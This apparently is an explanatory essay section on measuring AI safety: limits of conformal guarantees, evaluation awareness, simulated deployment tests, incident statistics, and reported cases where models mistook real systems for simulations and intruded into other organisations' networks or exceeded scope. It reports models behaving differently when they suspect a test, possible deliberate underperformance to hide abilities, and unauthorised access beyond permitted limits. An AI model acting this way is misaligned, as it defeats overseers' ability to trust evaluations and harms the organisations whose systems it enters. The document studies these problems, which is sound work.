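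As in other uses of conformal prediction, the guarantee doesn't require accurate predictions, but the 90% is an average, so the other 10% of prompts may include most of the dangerous ones. The guarantee allows responses to the same prompt to depend on one another, as when an attacker learns from each attempt. But it requires the prompts to be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, so a new kind of attack can invalidate it.

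With limited data, the guaranteed coverage can be much lower than 90%. Davidov and colleagues' formula subtracts a margin that depends on the number of calibration prompts and on how likely the tester was to sample each prompt enough times to check its bound. With 10,000 prompts and at least a one-in-ten chance of sampling each one enough, the margin can be 25 percentage points if the tester wants 95% confidence. The proof would guarantee only 65% coverage in that case, though actual coverage may well be higher.

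### When a model recognises a test

If a model can recognize that an input belongs to a test and behaves differently as a result, there is a distribution shift between test and use, even when the tasks look the same to a person. Developers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, but does so 2% of the time otherwise. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, while its rate in real use is 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%. More trials would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 1.9%.

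The newest models often recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve. The concern is reasonable, but greater awareness doesn't by itself show that a model would behave worse outside a test.

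Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that given GPT-6 Astra's evaluation awareness, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment," according to the news site Transformer. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

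Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

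The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results. In the example above, the tester could calculate the true rate only by knowing how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. An assessment needs evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model with this property could recognise every test and still give reliable results.

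### Testing on realistic tasks

One response is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment on tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

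These 54,000 tasks are better evidence about coding work at OpenAI than invented scenarios would be. If a failure never occurred in that many independent trials, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000. But tasks from the same project are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's employees are also not typical of its customers, and an agent that behaves well in a software company's code might behave differently with a hospital's records.

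The number of flags also depends on what the monitor can detect. If it catches half of all serious misbehaviour, the true rate is twice the measured one. Comparing two models is also misleading if one is harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, writing that if the model deliberately did badly to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

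Records from actual use avoid the difference between simulation and reality, but they are hard to compare. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why, using self-driving cars as an example. California required companies to report how often a car's automated system disengaged during testing, but the companies drove on different roads and reported disengagements differently. US crash reports don't include how far the cars drove.

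The same problems would affect incident reports about AI agents. Suppose one company reports 20 incidents in 10 million tasks and another reports 5 in one million. The second company has fewer incidents but two and a half times the rate. Even the rates would mislead if one company's agents did riskier work or its staff recorded only the incidents that customers complained about.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

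A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Their search for a hidden piece of information then led them to real systems. The models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

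Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity tests commonly include realistic details, so the evidence was harder to interpret than it would have been elsewhere. Ambiguous evidence should still change a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then finds something ten times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real rise from 1/99 to 10/99, a probability of about 9%. Three independent clues of that strength would raise the probability to 91%.

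Even a 9% chance that the system is real can be too high for the model to continue. Under the rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain claim, attacking at that probability is worthwhile only if the harm of breaking into a real system is less than about ten times the benefit of completing the exercise. A model with calibrated confidence about its situation would therefore have had reason to stop and ask well before it was sure the system was real.

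These incidents can't provide a reliable estimate of how often models make this mistake. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about the number of undiscovered incidents, but dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because most of those transcripts came from settings where the model had no opportunity to make the mistake. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a statement in which Anthropic cautioned that the first three incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

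The total number of runs is known for a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. If a model did this a fifth of the time, the chance of it not happening in any of 43 independent runs would be less than 1 in 10,000, so even a small test can quickly reveal a common failure under the right conditions.

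Newer models behaved better in the investigations that followed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may disappear when the models don't suspect one.
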